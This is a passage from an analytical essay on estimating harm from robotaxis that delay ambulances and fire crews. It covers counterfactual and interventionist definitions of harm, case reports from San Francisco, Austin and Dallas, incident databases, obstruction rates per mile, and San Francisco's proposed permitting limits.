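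Hammitt and co-authors made a related argument in 2020 about the "premature deaths" that researchers attribute to air pollution. Data on mortality, even from a randomised trial, can't reveal how many people died sooner because of an exposure, but they can reveal the total life-years lost. An invented example with four patients shows why. Without a delay, they would live for another one, two, three and four years. In an otherwise identical group that experiences the delay, one dies immediately and the others live for one, two and three years. There are at least two explanations:

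- Each patient lost one year, so the delay hastened four deaths.
- The patient who would have lived for four years died immediately, and the delay did not affect the others.

The data and the total loss of four life-years are the same in both cases. Researchers can calculate that total because it depends only on the average length of life in each group, but they can't determine how much of it each patient lost.

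Air-pollution researchers commonly report both measures. *Methods Matter*, a review of health assessments for Switzerland, found that the assessments most often covered premature deaths and years of life lost in adults. For ambulance delays, measuring life-years would reveal differences in harm that are lost when only deaths are counted. The 100 excess deaths would amount to 1,000 lost life-years if those people would otherwise have lived for ten more years, but only about 10 if they had about five weeks left.

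Life-years are harder to measure, though. Researchers must follow patients until they die or estimate how long the survivors will live, but hospitals often record only whether a patient was alive at discharge or after 30 days. Which measure is better depends on the question. Greenland and Robins judge that the excess fraction suits questions about whether an illness occurs by a certain time, while direct measures of timing may be more relevant when it matters how soon it occurs.

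### Whether counterfactual harm should guide decisions

If a delay has no benefits, people can decide to remove it without knowing exactly how many deaths it caused. That number matters when a system also does some good. For example, an AI dispatch tool might send ambulances to some patients sooner and to others later, and reduce deaths from 5,000 to 4,900. It could have saved 100 people and killed nobody, or saved 1,000 and killed 900.

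Sarvet and Stensrud call the usual way of judging such a tool interventionist. A treatment causes interventionist harm if people with the same relevant features do worse on average with it than without it. By this standard, the tool is an improvement unless the city can identify a group whose death rate the tool raises.

A rule based on counterfactual harm might reject the tool. Richens and colleagues propose a "harm-averse" score that gives extra weight to harm. If a death caused counts twice as much as a death prevented, the tool is worth using only if it causes fewer than 100 deaths. The data are consistent with any number from zero to 4,900, so they can't show whether the tool meets that condition.

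Sarvet and Stensrud conclude from this kind of case that policymakers who optimise for counterfactual harm will in general let more people die. If the city rejects the tool, 100 more patients die. They add that no patient will learn which of the four rows of the table they belonged to, so nobody can check by direct observation whether such a policy achieved its aim. Dawid and Senn go further in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), calling the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided".

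The case for counterfactuals is clearest from the patient's side. In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with or without a drug. The drug may have no effect on deaths, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. If it also relieves pain, everyone would want it in the first case. In the second, many people would refuse it, though someone in unbearable pain might accept the risk.

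They also show how a second source of data can sometimes distinguish these possibilities. In another invented trial, 49% of men survive with a drug and 21% survive without it, and the figures for women are almost identical. The researchers then survey people who were free to choose whether to take the drug. Among men, 70% took it, and the survival rate was 70% both for those who took it and for those who didn't.

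Men who avoided the drug and survived make up 21% of all men (30% × 70%). Only 21% of men in the trial survive without the drug, so these men must be the only ones who can. By the same reasoning, the men who took the drug and survived, 49% of all men, are the only ones who can survive with it. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and kills 21%, for a net gain of 28 percentage points. The women in the survey had different survival rates, and the same calculation shows that the drug saves 28% of women and kills none.

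The trial alone did not reveal this difference. Mueller and Pearl later defended the counterfactual approach as vital for effective policies. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, replied that an interventionist can reach the same result by treating each man's choice as one of his features. The drug raises the death rate from 30% to 100% among men who would avoid it and lowers the rate from 100% to 30% among men who would take it. A doctor who asks each man what he would choose therefore knows who should not have the drug. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, when researchers can properly combine the two kinds of data, either both approaches detect harm or neither does.

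The rejoinder is convincing about detecting harm, but it does not show that the two approaches will always lead to the same decision. Mueller and Pearl's example is also extreme, as they acknowledge, because it depends on patients who are remarkably good at avoiding whatever would kill them. Surveys of this kind are unlikely to help with delays, because nobody chooses to wait behind a robotaxi, but dispatchers' decisions about whom to reach first might contain similar information.

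Sawant and Stensrud (2025) object in *Counterfactual Harm* that the counterfactual approach can rank treatments in a circle. They invent two trials of antibiotics for latent tuberculosis. The possible outcomes, from worst to best, are death, extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them.

| Treatment | Outcomes |
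|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 are cured with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/6 are cured without side effects |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, because a cure with side effects is better than any outcome without treatment. At least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones, because either result of the weak drug is better than extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis. Yet at least two-thirds would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A hospital that switched whenever a new treatment helped at least as many people as it harmed could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than with no treatment.

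The example is a good argument against counting winners and losers without considering how much they gain or lose. It is a weaker argument against the definition used by Richens and colleagues, which accounts for the size of the loss. If the default also stays fixed, their method gives each treatment a single score, so the ranking can't be circular. Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge that the problem disappears when there are only two outcomes, such as life and death, and that weighting harm and benefit equally then leads to the same decisions as the interventionist approach.

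*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) is the most recent defence. It responds partly to an example by Gelman and Mikhaeil, in which someone playing Russian roulette must choose between a gun that kills one time in six and one that kills one time in seven. A rule that gives only half credit for a life saved by choosing the safer gun can absurdly recommend the more dangerous one.

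Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge who can release people before trial or impose cash bail. About 86% avoid rearrest with bail and 83% without it. If each person's outcomes with and without bail are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm done by the state's coercion. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences are consistent as long as they cover what would have happened as well as what did. If they cover only the actual results, they can be circular, ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A.

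That answers the charge of incoherence, but a consistent preference can still be a bad basis for policy. Koch and colleagues also report that when there are two options, any counterfactual rule that researchers can always evaluate from experimental data ranks them the same way as some ordinary rule based on actual outcomes. A rule that gives extra weight to harm and reaches a different decision must therefore rely on bounds or untestable assumptions.

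For the ambulance delay, Sarvet and Stensrud would report the risk difference of 0.1 percentage points, for all patients and for any group a dispatcher could recognise. Richens and colleagues, or Mueller and Pearl, would want separate figures for people killed and people saved, even if those were only ranges. Under either approach, a delay that helps nobody should be eliminated.

The two sides could disagree about whether to keep the robotaxis. Suppose a fleet prevents 150 crash deaths and causes none, but kills 100 ambulance patients through delays and saves none. An interventionist would count 50 fewer deaths and keep the cars. Someone who gives double weight to the deaths the cars cause would remove them, because those 100 deaths would count as 200, more than the 150 prevented. Both sides accept the same estimates but disagree about whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent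 one.

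## Case reports and incident databases

That example uses invented numbers because nobody appears to have measured how many ambulance patients real robotaxis have harmed. Most public information comes from case reports, which are accounts of single events by people who were there or who reconstructed them later.

### A death in San Francisco

On the night of August 14, 2023, a city bus struck Sammy Davis, a 69-year-old pedestrian, near Seventh and Harrison Streets in San Francisco. Davis had started to cross behind the stationary bus and fell as it pulled away, according to a joint statement by the city's fire department and transit agency quoted by SFist (2023). Nobody on the bus noticed. Davis had serious head injuries and was bleeding so heavily from one leg that paramedics applied a tourniquet. He died 20 to 30 minutes after reaching the hospital.

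Several robotaxis operated by Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, were caught in the traffic jam at the scene. The next day a paramedic wrote an internal memo, which Friedman quotes at length in *A Bus Driver Killed a Man, the City Blamed Tech*. The paramedic reported that two Cruise cars had blocked the only open lanes, that the ambulance could not leave at first, and that this delay, "no matter how minimal", had contributed to a poor outcome. The death attracted little attention until Forbes obtained the memo through a public records request and published the story about two weeks later.

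Cruise denied that its cars had held up the ambulance and showed journalists its own video. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* gives the most careful reconstruction, based on the footage. A fire truck had parked across the left lanes of the one-way street to protect the crash site, and the ambulance pulled up behind a Cruise car. The memo was wrong about the lanes. Both Cruise cars were in the same lane, one in front of the other, and other traffic kept squeezing past on the right. The front car left before the paramedics had loaded Davis into the ambulance. The rear car stood still for more than six minutes, including about one minute after they had loaded him. The fire truck then backed up, and the ambulance drove around the stalled car on the left.

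The best estimate of how long the car delayed the ambulance seems to be about a minute. The six minutes are mostly irrelevant, because for most of that time the ambulance was not ready to go. Popular Science's *Self-driving taxis blocked an ambulance and the patient died* cites footage in which the ambulance got around the car roughly 90 seconds after loading. Cruise also cited 90 seconds, but according to Gizmodo's *A Robotaxi Was Blamed for a San Francisco Man's Death*, the company counted from when Davis was put on a stretcher. Cruise argued that the true delay was zero because the ambulance could have used the right lane, though Understanding AI notes that this lane may have been too narrow.

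It is much harder to say how that minute affected Davis. Two emergency physicians told Understanding AI that the delay was unlikely to have made a difference to someone so badly hurt. Hospital staff also had at least 20 minutes with Davis and could not save him, which suggests that he was already beyond saving by the time the ambulance was ready to leave. But nobody can rule out that he was among the few patients for whom a minute matters, or that the delay brought his death forward slightly.

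The words "no matter how minimal" show that the paramedic's conclusion did not depend on the length of the delay. It rested on a general belief that lost time is bad for people with severe injuries. That belief may well be true across a thousand such patients, but it doesn't show what happened to any one of them.

In September the fire department and the transit agency announced that the fire chief "has not attributed this pedestrian death to Cruise AVs". The statement corrected press reports about the chief's opinion, but it did not deny that the cars had delayed the ambulance, and it contained no medical finding. Gizmodo went too far in taking it to mean that Cruise was not at fault, as did Friedman in writing that the city had definitively rejected claims of Cruise's involvement. The statement also came partly from the agency whose bus had struck Davis. The fire department had warned state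 regulators against expanding robotaxi services a few days before the crash.

The case establishes a delay fairly well, because timestamped video of the street can show how long the ambulance waited after its crew was ready to leave, but no such video could show whether Davis would have survived if he had reached the surgeons a minute sooner.

Often even the length of the delay is unknown. In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, an August 2023 presentation, the City and County of San Francisco complained that Cruise did not disclose how long its cars' unexpected stops lasted. The city's own records described incidents lasting from minutes to hours. Investigators could time the stop near Davis because Cruise chose to show its footage, and it had good reason to, since the footage contradicted the memo.

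### Austin and Dallas

On March 1, 2026, a gunman in downtown Austin killed three people and injured 15 others. About eight minutes after the first emergency call, a Waymo robotaxi stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route. A bystander's video of the encounter spread widely. According to The Texas Tribune, a police officer moved the car within two minutes of arriving, and a spokesperson for the ambulance service said the incident had not significantly affected patient care.

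A longer blockage that night received less attention. The Austin Chronicle reports that at a council hearing in April, a fire commander described four or five Waymos lined up at a junction with ambulances stuck behind them. Firefighters and police tried to wave the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic lights, but the cars moved only after someone reached Waymo's remote staff. The officials' assurance about patient care referred to the first blockage.

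Such assurances are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose the delays that night had raised the risk of death by one percentage point for each of the 18 people the gunman shot or otherwise hurt. The expected number of extra deaths would be 0.18, with about an 83% chance that the delays had killed nobody. Officials who reviewed the patients' records would most likely find no effect, and they would be right about that night. Over a hundred such nights, however, the delays would cause about 18 deaths.

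In late May a gas explosion destroyed an apartment building in Dallas and killed three people. KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026) describes how a deputy constable tried to move an empty Waymo stopped sideways on a nearby street. The deputy told the car to go forward and reached in to grab the wheel. A remote assistant then came on the line, reported a problem with the system and asked for the deputy's agency and badge number before releasing the car. The encounter lasted about three and a half minutes.

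It is not clear that any fire engine waited that long, or at all. Waymo said the car had been making a three-point turn and that other vehicles passed unimpeded. FOX 35 Orlando's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* describes the route as partially blocked. The constable recalled that another engine with hoses was coming down the street just as the assistant released the car. The explosion was unrelated to Waymo, and one fire crew was already at the building before the blast, responding to a reported gas leak.

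| Event | How long the cars were in the way | Delay to emergency crews | Evidence about outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2023 | Over six minutes | About one minute, disputed by Cruise | Two doctors thought a minute unlikely to matter |
| Austin, first blockage | About two minutes after police arrived | The length of a detour | Officials reported no significant effect on care |
| Austin, second blockage | Several minutes | Several ambulances queued, for an unknown time each | No published assessment |
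| Dallas, 2026 | About three and a half minutes | Unclear, possibly none | No injury traced to the car |

The second column is the easiest to fill in and usually supplies the headline, but the harm depends on the third. A car can stand in the road for six minutes and delay a crew by only one, or stand there for two minutes and just make a crew take a short detour.

### NHTSA's letter and what followed

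NHTSA warned developers on July 8, 2026, after these cases had made the news. It described a "clear pattern" of interference, which is stronger evidence than any single case because repeated failures of the same kind are hard to attribute to chance. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, called the inability to detect and respond to emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency", which in safety engineering means that a system lacks an ability it needs even when every part works as designed. He also noted that human drivers who impede emergency crews can be fined or even jailed.

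Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that NHTSA did not identify any specific incidents or companies, so outsiders can't check the pattern of interference. A week later, Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reported that NHTSA had still not opened a safety investigation into the problem, though it often does for similar concerns.

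Morrison wanted developers to present their solutions at meetings by the end of July, but their answers do not appear to be public. Waymo declined to comment to Axios. *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week*, an article on the little-known website Live in the Future, attributes that figure, which covers California alone, to a company spokesperson responding to the letter. If the figure is right, the vast majority of encounters presumably pass without trouble, but it doesn't show how much time crews lost in the others.

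A week after the letter, the federal government was developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). In November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

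The second recall is the closest to the problem in the letter. A police lieutenant told the Austin hearing that officers had seen driverless cars struggle with human traffic control since July 2023. But Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains that the recall followed a collision, in which a Waymo followed the directions of an officer who was then briefly obstructed. Waymo completed the software update on November 6. The update may or may not help in a case like Austin's, where the cars did not move. The freeway recall shows that a company may recall its cars without waiting for an injury, since Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in those incidents.

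### Thalidomide and rofecoxib

Drug safety offers a useful comparison, because regulators have long collected doctors' reports of suspected side effects. In December 1961 William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, published a short letter in *The Lancet* about thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness. He had seen severe abnormalities in almost 20% of the babies whose mothers had taken it, compared with about 1.5% of babies in general. Many had malformed limbs of a kind most doctors rarely see. In Germany, a warning from the paediatrician Widukind Lenz had already led the manufacturer to withdraw the drug in November. By then it had been on sale for four years.

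Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, raised the risk of heart attacks. Many of its users were older patients with arthritis, who often have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking the drug would have seen nothing unusual.

The manufacturer, Merck, withdrew rofecoxib after a randomised trial of whether it prevented bowel growths. Bresalier and colleagues reported in 2005 that patients on the drug had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 on placebo. A doctor with 200 patients like these would expect about three such events a year instead of one or two, a difference the doctor couldn't distinguish from chance. An earlier trial had also found more heart attacks with rofecoxib than with another painkiller, but Merck had argued that the other drug might be protecting the heart.

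Graham and co-authors (2005) estimated that rofecoxib caused between 88,000 and 140,000 excess cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. They combined the relative risks found in trials with the usual rate of heart attacks among similar patients and how much of the drug Americans had taken. Much of the range reflects uncertainty about that usual rate. Thalidomide harmed fewer people, roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, though estimates vary, but a handful of alert doctors could detect the harm. Detecting the harm from rofecoxib required trials and the records of very large numbers of patients.

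The relative risk in the rofecoxib trial was about 1.9, far above the 1.02 for the invented ambulance delay. If doctors could not recognise a near doubling of risk from their own cases, paramedics have no realistic chance of recognising a 2% increase.

Robotaxis can cause harms like those of both drugs. A car that freezes for minutes in front of an ambulance is a new and distinctive failure, like the malformed limbs, so a few reports are enough to show that it exists. Both doctors interviewed by Understanding AI pointed out that human drivers also get in the way of ambulances. But human drivers seldom sit motionless while a paramedic shouts at them. Any resulting deaths are harder to identify from reports, like the heart attacks, because critically ill people often die even when the ambulance is on time.

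Case reports can therefore be good evidence that something needs fixing even when they can't be used to estimate the number of deaths. After the 2023 incidents, San Francisco's fire department asked for a way to take manual control of a stalled car, a way to talk to its remote operators without leaning through the window, and automatic warnings to keep cars away from emergencies. In Dallas, a remote assistant insisted on a badge number while a building burned nearby. In Austin, officials expected companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet away from a major emergency, but Waymo's exclusion zone on March 1 was much smaller. These problems have fairly obvious remedies, which companies can start on without a mortality study.

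Minor errors are even harder to notice. If a hospital's software starts ranking the right diagnosis third instead of second, there is no obvious incident for anyone to report, so a lack of case reports is very weak evidence that the software is safe.

The reports that do appear are also a biased sample. Paramedics are more likely to write a memo about a delay, and journalists to cover it, when the patient dies. Someone who read only these stories might conclude that patients usually die when an ambulance is blocked. But a delay that did kill a patient may go unreported if the crew lost only a minute in heavy traffic and forgot about it.

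San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told state regulators in August 2023 that her department's 55 reports of trouble with driverless cars might not sound like many, but "if it's your family, it's a lot" (SFGate, 2023). That is a good reason to investigate each case, but a city can't tell from individual cases whether the cars cause one death a year or twenty.

### How an obstruction becomes a fatal AI incident

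Several organisations collect cases like these in databases, which policymakers may be tempted to use as a measure of AI harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that gathers news articles and uses AI to write summaries and explain each event's classification. The database calls an event an "incident" if an AI system has led to harm and a "hazard" if the system could have done so. The OECD warns readers not to treat the entries as its official views.

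The Davis case appears there as an incident, under the OECD's *Cruise Robotaxis Block Ambulance, Contributing to Pedestrian Death in San Francisco* (2023). The entry lists "Physical (death)" as one type of harm and treats the delay as a direct factor in the poor outcome. The summary includes Cruise's denial but not the fire chief's later statement. The explanations attached to several of the articles acknowledge the dispute but still classify the event as an incident because an official agency had linked the cars to the harm, so in effect a credible allegation was enough for the classification.

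The standard was even looser in the Dallas case, where nobody had traced an injury to the car. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* classifies the event as an incident because the delay was itself "a harm-related event", and it again lists death as a type of harm. Yet its explanation also refers to "potentially delaying" firefighters and to a risk of harm, which sounds like a hazard.

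There is a reasonable case for counting obstructions as incidents. Blocking a fire engine disrupts a service that people's lives depend on, and a database limited to proven injuries would leave out almost all diffuse degradation. But labeling these incidents "fatal" can mislead. Someone who searched for fatal incidents and added up the deaths would count one in San Francisco, caused by a bus, and three in Dallas, caused by a gas explosion. No one has shown that a robotaxi caused any of these deaths.

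Double counting is another problem. The OECD lists NHTSA's July letter as a separate incident, under the title *US Regulators Warn Self-Driving Car Companies Over Interference with Emergency Responders*. The letter adds one to the count even though it described events that had already happened, some of which may have their own entries. The separate AI Incident Database also has a report on the Davis case, so a researcher who combined the two sources would need to remove duplicates by hand.

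Allegations and duplicates inflate the incident count, while events that no journalist covered are missing from it, so the count could be too high or too low. It can also rise because newspapers have become more interested in robotaxis, even if the cars are behaving better. A change in the count is therefore not reliable evidence of a similar change in harm.

A database could be more useful if each entry recorded the length of the obstruction, the delay to the crew and the patient's outcome separately, and named anyone who linked one to another. The entry for Davis would list an obstruction of over six minutes, a disputed delay of about one minute and a death. It would also record that a paramedic blamed the delay, two doctors doubted it mattered, and the fire chief did not attribute the death to Cruise.

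## Monitoring deployed systems: rates of obstruction and error

A memo or database entry shows that an incident happened, but not the rate at which such incidents happen. To calculate the rate, analysts divide the number of incidents by an exposure denominator, which is the number of miles, encounters, patients or conversations in which an incident could have occurred. The choice of denominator can affect the rate as much as the incident count does.

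### Miles, months and encounters

San Francisco's fire department has kept the best-known record of robotaxis obstructing emergency crews. By August 7, 2023, the city had about 50 written reports from that year, or roughly seven a month. Understanding AI later counted more than 60 incidents over the more than 4 million miles that Waymo and Cruise had driven in the city since January, or fewer than one per 60,000 miles.

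An American driver covers sixty thousand miles in about four or five years. One driver who got in firefighters' way that often would be a minor problem, but a city full of such drivers would be a nuisance. Some of the incidents were fairly innocuous, such as cars driving through a fire scene without seriously hindering the crew, so the rate of true obstructions was lower.

Encounters with emergency vehicles are a better denominator than miles, because a car on an empty street has no chance to block an ambulance. The blog Live in the Future attributes to a Waymo spokesperson the figure of 50,000 encounters a week in California. It calculates that this is about one every 40 miles, assuming that California accounts for half of the roughly 4 million miles Waymo drives each week. If cars met emergency vehicles at that rate in 2023, the fire department received fewer than one report per 1,500 encounters.

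According to the blog, the spokesperson also said that Waymo "appropriately interacts" with emergency crews in the overwhelming majority of encounters. If that means 99%, the cars mishandle 500 encounters a week in California, but only five if it means 99.99%. The blog points out that nobody has defined "appropriately". It is also unclear what counts as an encounter. Including cases where a car passes a parked police car with its lights on and doesn't need to respond would lower the failure rate without showing how the car handles an ambulance coming up behind it.

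The rate of obstructions can also fall while their number rises. If a company halves its obstructions per mile while driving four times as many miles, it blocks twice as many emergency crews. A regulator judging the software can reasonably look at failures per encounter. But the risk to the city's patients depends on the share of ambulance trips that robotaxis delay, which rises with the size of the fleet even if the software stays the same.

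### Reports nobody writes

The more recent count is much lower. GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026) cites at least 31 fire department reports since April 2025, or about two a month. GrowSF is an advocacy group that strongly supports Waymo, but a fire department spokesperson gave the same total in ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).

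The cars may well have improved. Robotaxi trips in the city had reached about 400,000 a month by December 2024, so the smaller number of reports probably covers many more miles. But Waymo stopped publishing its local trip numbers in 2025, so nobody outside the company and its regulators can calculate the rate of reports.

Firefighters may also have become less likely to write reports. According to ABC7 San Francisco, an officer writes each report and sends it to a deputy chief, who takes it up with the company. When a robotaxi is in the way, crews first try to drive around it. The city's busiest fire engine answers about 9,100 calls a year, or 25 a day, and its officers have little reason to write a report about a 20-second detour. The short delays that make up diffuse degradation are therefore the most likely to go unreported.

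San Francisco said in 2023 that it had received almost 600 reports of driverless car incidents of all kinds since the service began, and that these were "likely a fraction" of the true number. City officials were then arguing against letting the companies expand, which gave firefighters a good reason to document every problem. If that reason weakened, the count could fall even if the cars behaved the same.

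Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor, wants companies to pay a fee when their self-driving cars impede an emergency response. If the city starts billing for obstructions, crews will probably report more of them, even if the cars behave no worse.

### No figures for human drivers

Even a complete count would not show whether robotaxis are worse than the cars they replace. Understanding AI found no comparable statistics for human drivers, and guessed that driverless cars were the bigger nuisance but could not say by how much.

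Crash data are more informative because they can be compared with a human baseline. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, described in the same article, covered 3.8 million driverless miles and found no successful injury claims against Waymo. A typical human driver causes about one every 1.1 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been expected to cause between three and four, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 3%. Sixty obstructions in 4 million miles can't support a similar conclusion, because we don't know whether human drivers would cause 6 or 600 over that distance.

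Traffic tickets are a poor substitute. California fines drivers $490 for failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, but an ambulance crew on its way to a patient doesn't stop to write a ticket. Cameras on ambulances would probably work better. A city could review footage from a sample of trips and record every vehicle that held up the crew, whether it had a driver or not. This would produce obstruction rates for both kinds of vehicle without relying on anyone to file a report.

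### San Francisco's proposed limits

In September 2025 the board of the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), a local transport planning agency, approved a proposal to use rates like these to decide how widely robotaxis may operate. SFCTA's *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025) does not legally bind robotaxi companies, because California leaves cities little control over driverless cars. It is still the most detailed public attempt to quantify acceptable obstruction.

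A company would start by testing with a safety driver in the car. It would then run a free driverless pilot, mainly in residential areas, in the evening and at no more than 25 miles per hour. Three commercial stages would follow. The first would keep the same restrictions but allow fares and a larger fleet, the second would add midday service and most of the city outside the urban core, and the third would allow service everywhere at all hours.

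To enter each stage, the company would have to stay below a set of limits. These are the ones for problems other than crashes, per 100 million miles:

| Measure | Driverless pilot | Commercial 1 | Commercial 2 | Commercial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First responder obstructions | 7,000 | 3,000 | 400 | 200 |
| Unplanned stops over 2 minutes | 500,000 | 167,000 | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| Unplanned stops over 15 minutes | 50,000 | 17,000 | 2,500 | 1,300 |
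| Vehicle retrievals | 7,000 | 3,000 | 400 | 200 |

An obstruction is any incident in which first responders report that a driverless car kept them from doing their job. An unplanned stop occurs when the car stops in a travel lane while traffic should be moving, and a retrieval occurs when someone has to drive or tow the car away.

For crashes, SFCTA uses national averages for human drivers as placeholders, such as 75 injuries per 100 million miles, and keeps them the same at every stage. It had no human average for obstructions. Instead, it notes that its obstruction limits amount to roughly one a week. The permitted fleet grows from the pilot onwards, so staying near one a week requires a lower rate per mile. The limits therefore reflect how much obstruction a city might tolerate rather than how much harm an obstruction does.

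The fire department's 2023 reports amount to about 1,500 per 100 million miles for Waymo and Cruise combined. At that rate, the companies could have entered the first commercial stage but not the second. But California's regulators allowed both to sell rides throughout the city that year.

With 31 reports since April 2025, Waymo would meet the strictest limit if it drove at least 15.5 million miles in the city over those 15 months, or about a million a month. At December 2024's level of service, that is only 2.5 miles per trip, so Waymo probably passes if the reports are complete. If crews report only one obstruction in ten, it would have needed to drive ten million miles a month to meet the limit.

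Small counts also make these rates unreliable. A company can apply for the last stage after 5 million driverless miles. To meet the limit of 200 obstructions per 100 million miles at that point, it must have had fewer than ten. If obstructions occur independently, a company whose true rate is 150 has about a 22% chance of failing on its first try, and one whose true rate is 300 has about a 7% chance of passing. The problem is much worse for deaths, because the human average is 1.33 per 100 million miles. A single death in the first 75 million miles would put a company over the limit, and having no deaths in 5 million miles is almost no evidence that its true rate is below the limit.

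### A simulated company

Because real data were too incomplete, SFCTA tested its proposal on an imaginary company called Omicron. A simulation gave each Omicron car a daily mileage and a chance of crashing, stopping or blocking a crew. The agency based these chances on national crash statistics, state mileage reports, local records, and news and social media.

Omicron's record shows how strange rates can look early in a deployment. The company had one minor collision a month into its driverless pilot, so its collision rate at the end of the quarter was 324 per 100 million miles, against a limit of 132. The regulator placed it on provisional status and required the rate to decline every quarter. The rate did, reaching 77 by the following October, because the cars had driven more miles without a second collision.

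Later, the stops mattered most. Omicron had to wait until April 2027 to enter the final stage because it had too many stops of more than two minutes. A regulator that looked only at crashes would have let it expand in October 2025, 18 months earlier.

The simulation also shows that a rate can fall while the total rises. Between April 2027 and the end of 2032, Omicron's cumulative rate of obstructions fell from 31 to 18 per 100 million miles, but the number of obstructions per year rose from fewer than two to almost six because Omicron was driving far more.

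The results depend on the rates the agency entered, so they aren't evidence about real robotaxis. Omicron stopped for more than two minutes about 22,000 times and blocked first responders in 39 of those stops. Only real records could show whether that proportion, about one in 560, is realistic.

The simulated cars also fail at scattered times, but real cars can fail all at once. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve the cars at least 63 times and that at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services, with one ambulance delayed by 40 minutes.

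Under the strictest limits, a fleet would have to drive more than 30 million miles to be allowed the 63 retrievals, but only 1.5 million to be allowed the three obstructions, because a 40-minute ambulance delay counts the same as a 20-second one. An average over many months also hides the fact that all this happened during a citywide emergency, when crews presumably had less spare capacity than usual.

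SFCTA presents its limits mainly as a way to manage risk by restricting how many people a new system can affect before it has a track record. It distinguishes this from "proof of safety", which would need a rigorous statistical comparison of outcomes. That reading seems right, because a limit of 200 obstructions can be a sensible reason to hold back a fleet even if nobody knows how many patients that many would harm.

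### What regulators collect

The existing state and federal rules are extensive, but as of 2025 they did not produce the public figures needed to calculate a rate of obstruction. Waymo (2024) described these rules as comprehensive and robust in a comment to San Francisco officials.

| Rules in 2025 | Crashes | Miles driven | Stops and obstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | Yes | No | No |
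| California DMV, testing permit | Yes | Yes | No |
| California DMV, deployment permit | No | No | No |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Yes | Yes | Stoppages and blocked roads, but initial reports were heavily redacted |
| SFCTA's proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes, in public reports |

Under NHTSA's order, companies reported 681 collisions involving automated vehicles in San Francisco between July 2021 and mid-May 2025. The order doesn't require companies to report their mileage, so these reports alone can't show whether the collision rate is high or low.

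California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) collects mileage from companies that are testing self-driving cars, but not from those it has cleared for commercial deployment. According to SFCTA, reported miles fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024 even though Waymo's service was growing quickly, probably because Waymo was moving its cars from testing to deployment.

California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger services, comes closest to monitoring how often robotaxis obstruct streets. In 2023 it tracked their collisions but not blocked streets or interference with fire engines, as Firehouse's *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters* reported. Since January 2025 it has required companies to report details of stoppages, including whether they obstructed the road. But the companies asked it to keep these details confidential,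 and it has listed some such requests as "under review" for more than three years. The commission also sets no minimum safety standard.

In September 2023, Nancy Pelosi and Kevin Mullin, two members of Congress from the area, asked NHTSA for more detailed data on Cruise and Waymo (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2023). In July 2026, Mullin announced a bill that would have NHTSA write national standards for emergencies. The bill concentrates on response plans, hotlines and keeping cars out of emergency areas, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). These measures could reduce delays, but a city would still need counts of delays to find out whether they had.

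### Limits on minutes

California has also begun to regulate how fast companies respond. According to GrowSF, since July 1, 2026, they have had to answer a dedicated emergency hotline within 30 seconds, provide two-way communication inside each car and respect electronic boundaries around emergencies. Mullin's bill, which largely copies these rules, would give companies two minutes to comply with a request to keep their cars out of an area.

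Such limits are easy to check and address a real cause of delay. But a limit on answering the phone covers only the time between a firefighter's call and somebody picking up. In Dallas, the remote assistant who answered still wanted a badge number before releasing the car. The limit also excludes any delay before the firefighter calls. San Francisco's fire department told Understanding AI in 2023 that it did not give its crews mobile phones and had no plans to, so the link inside the car may matter more to them than the hotline.

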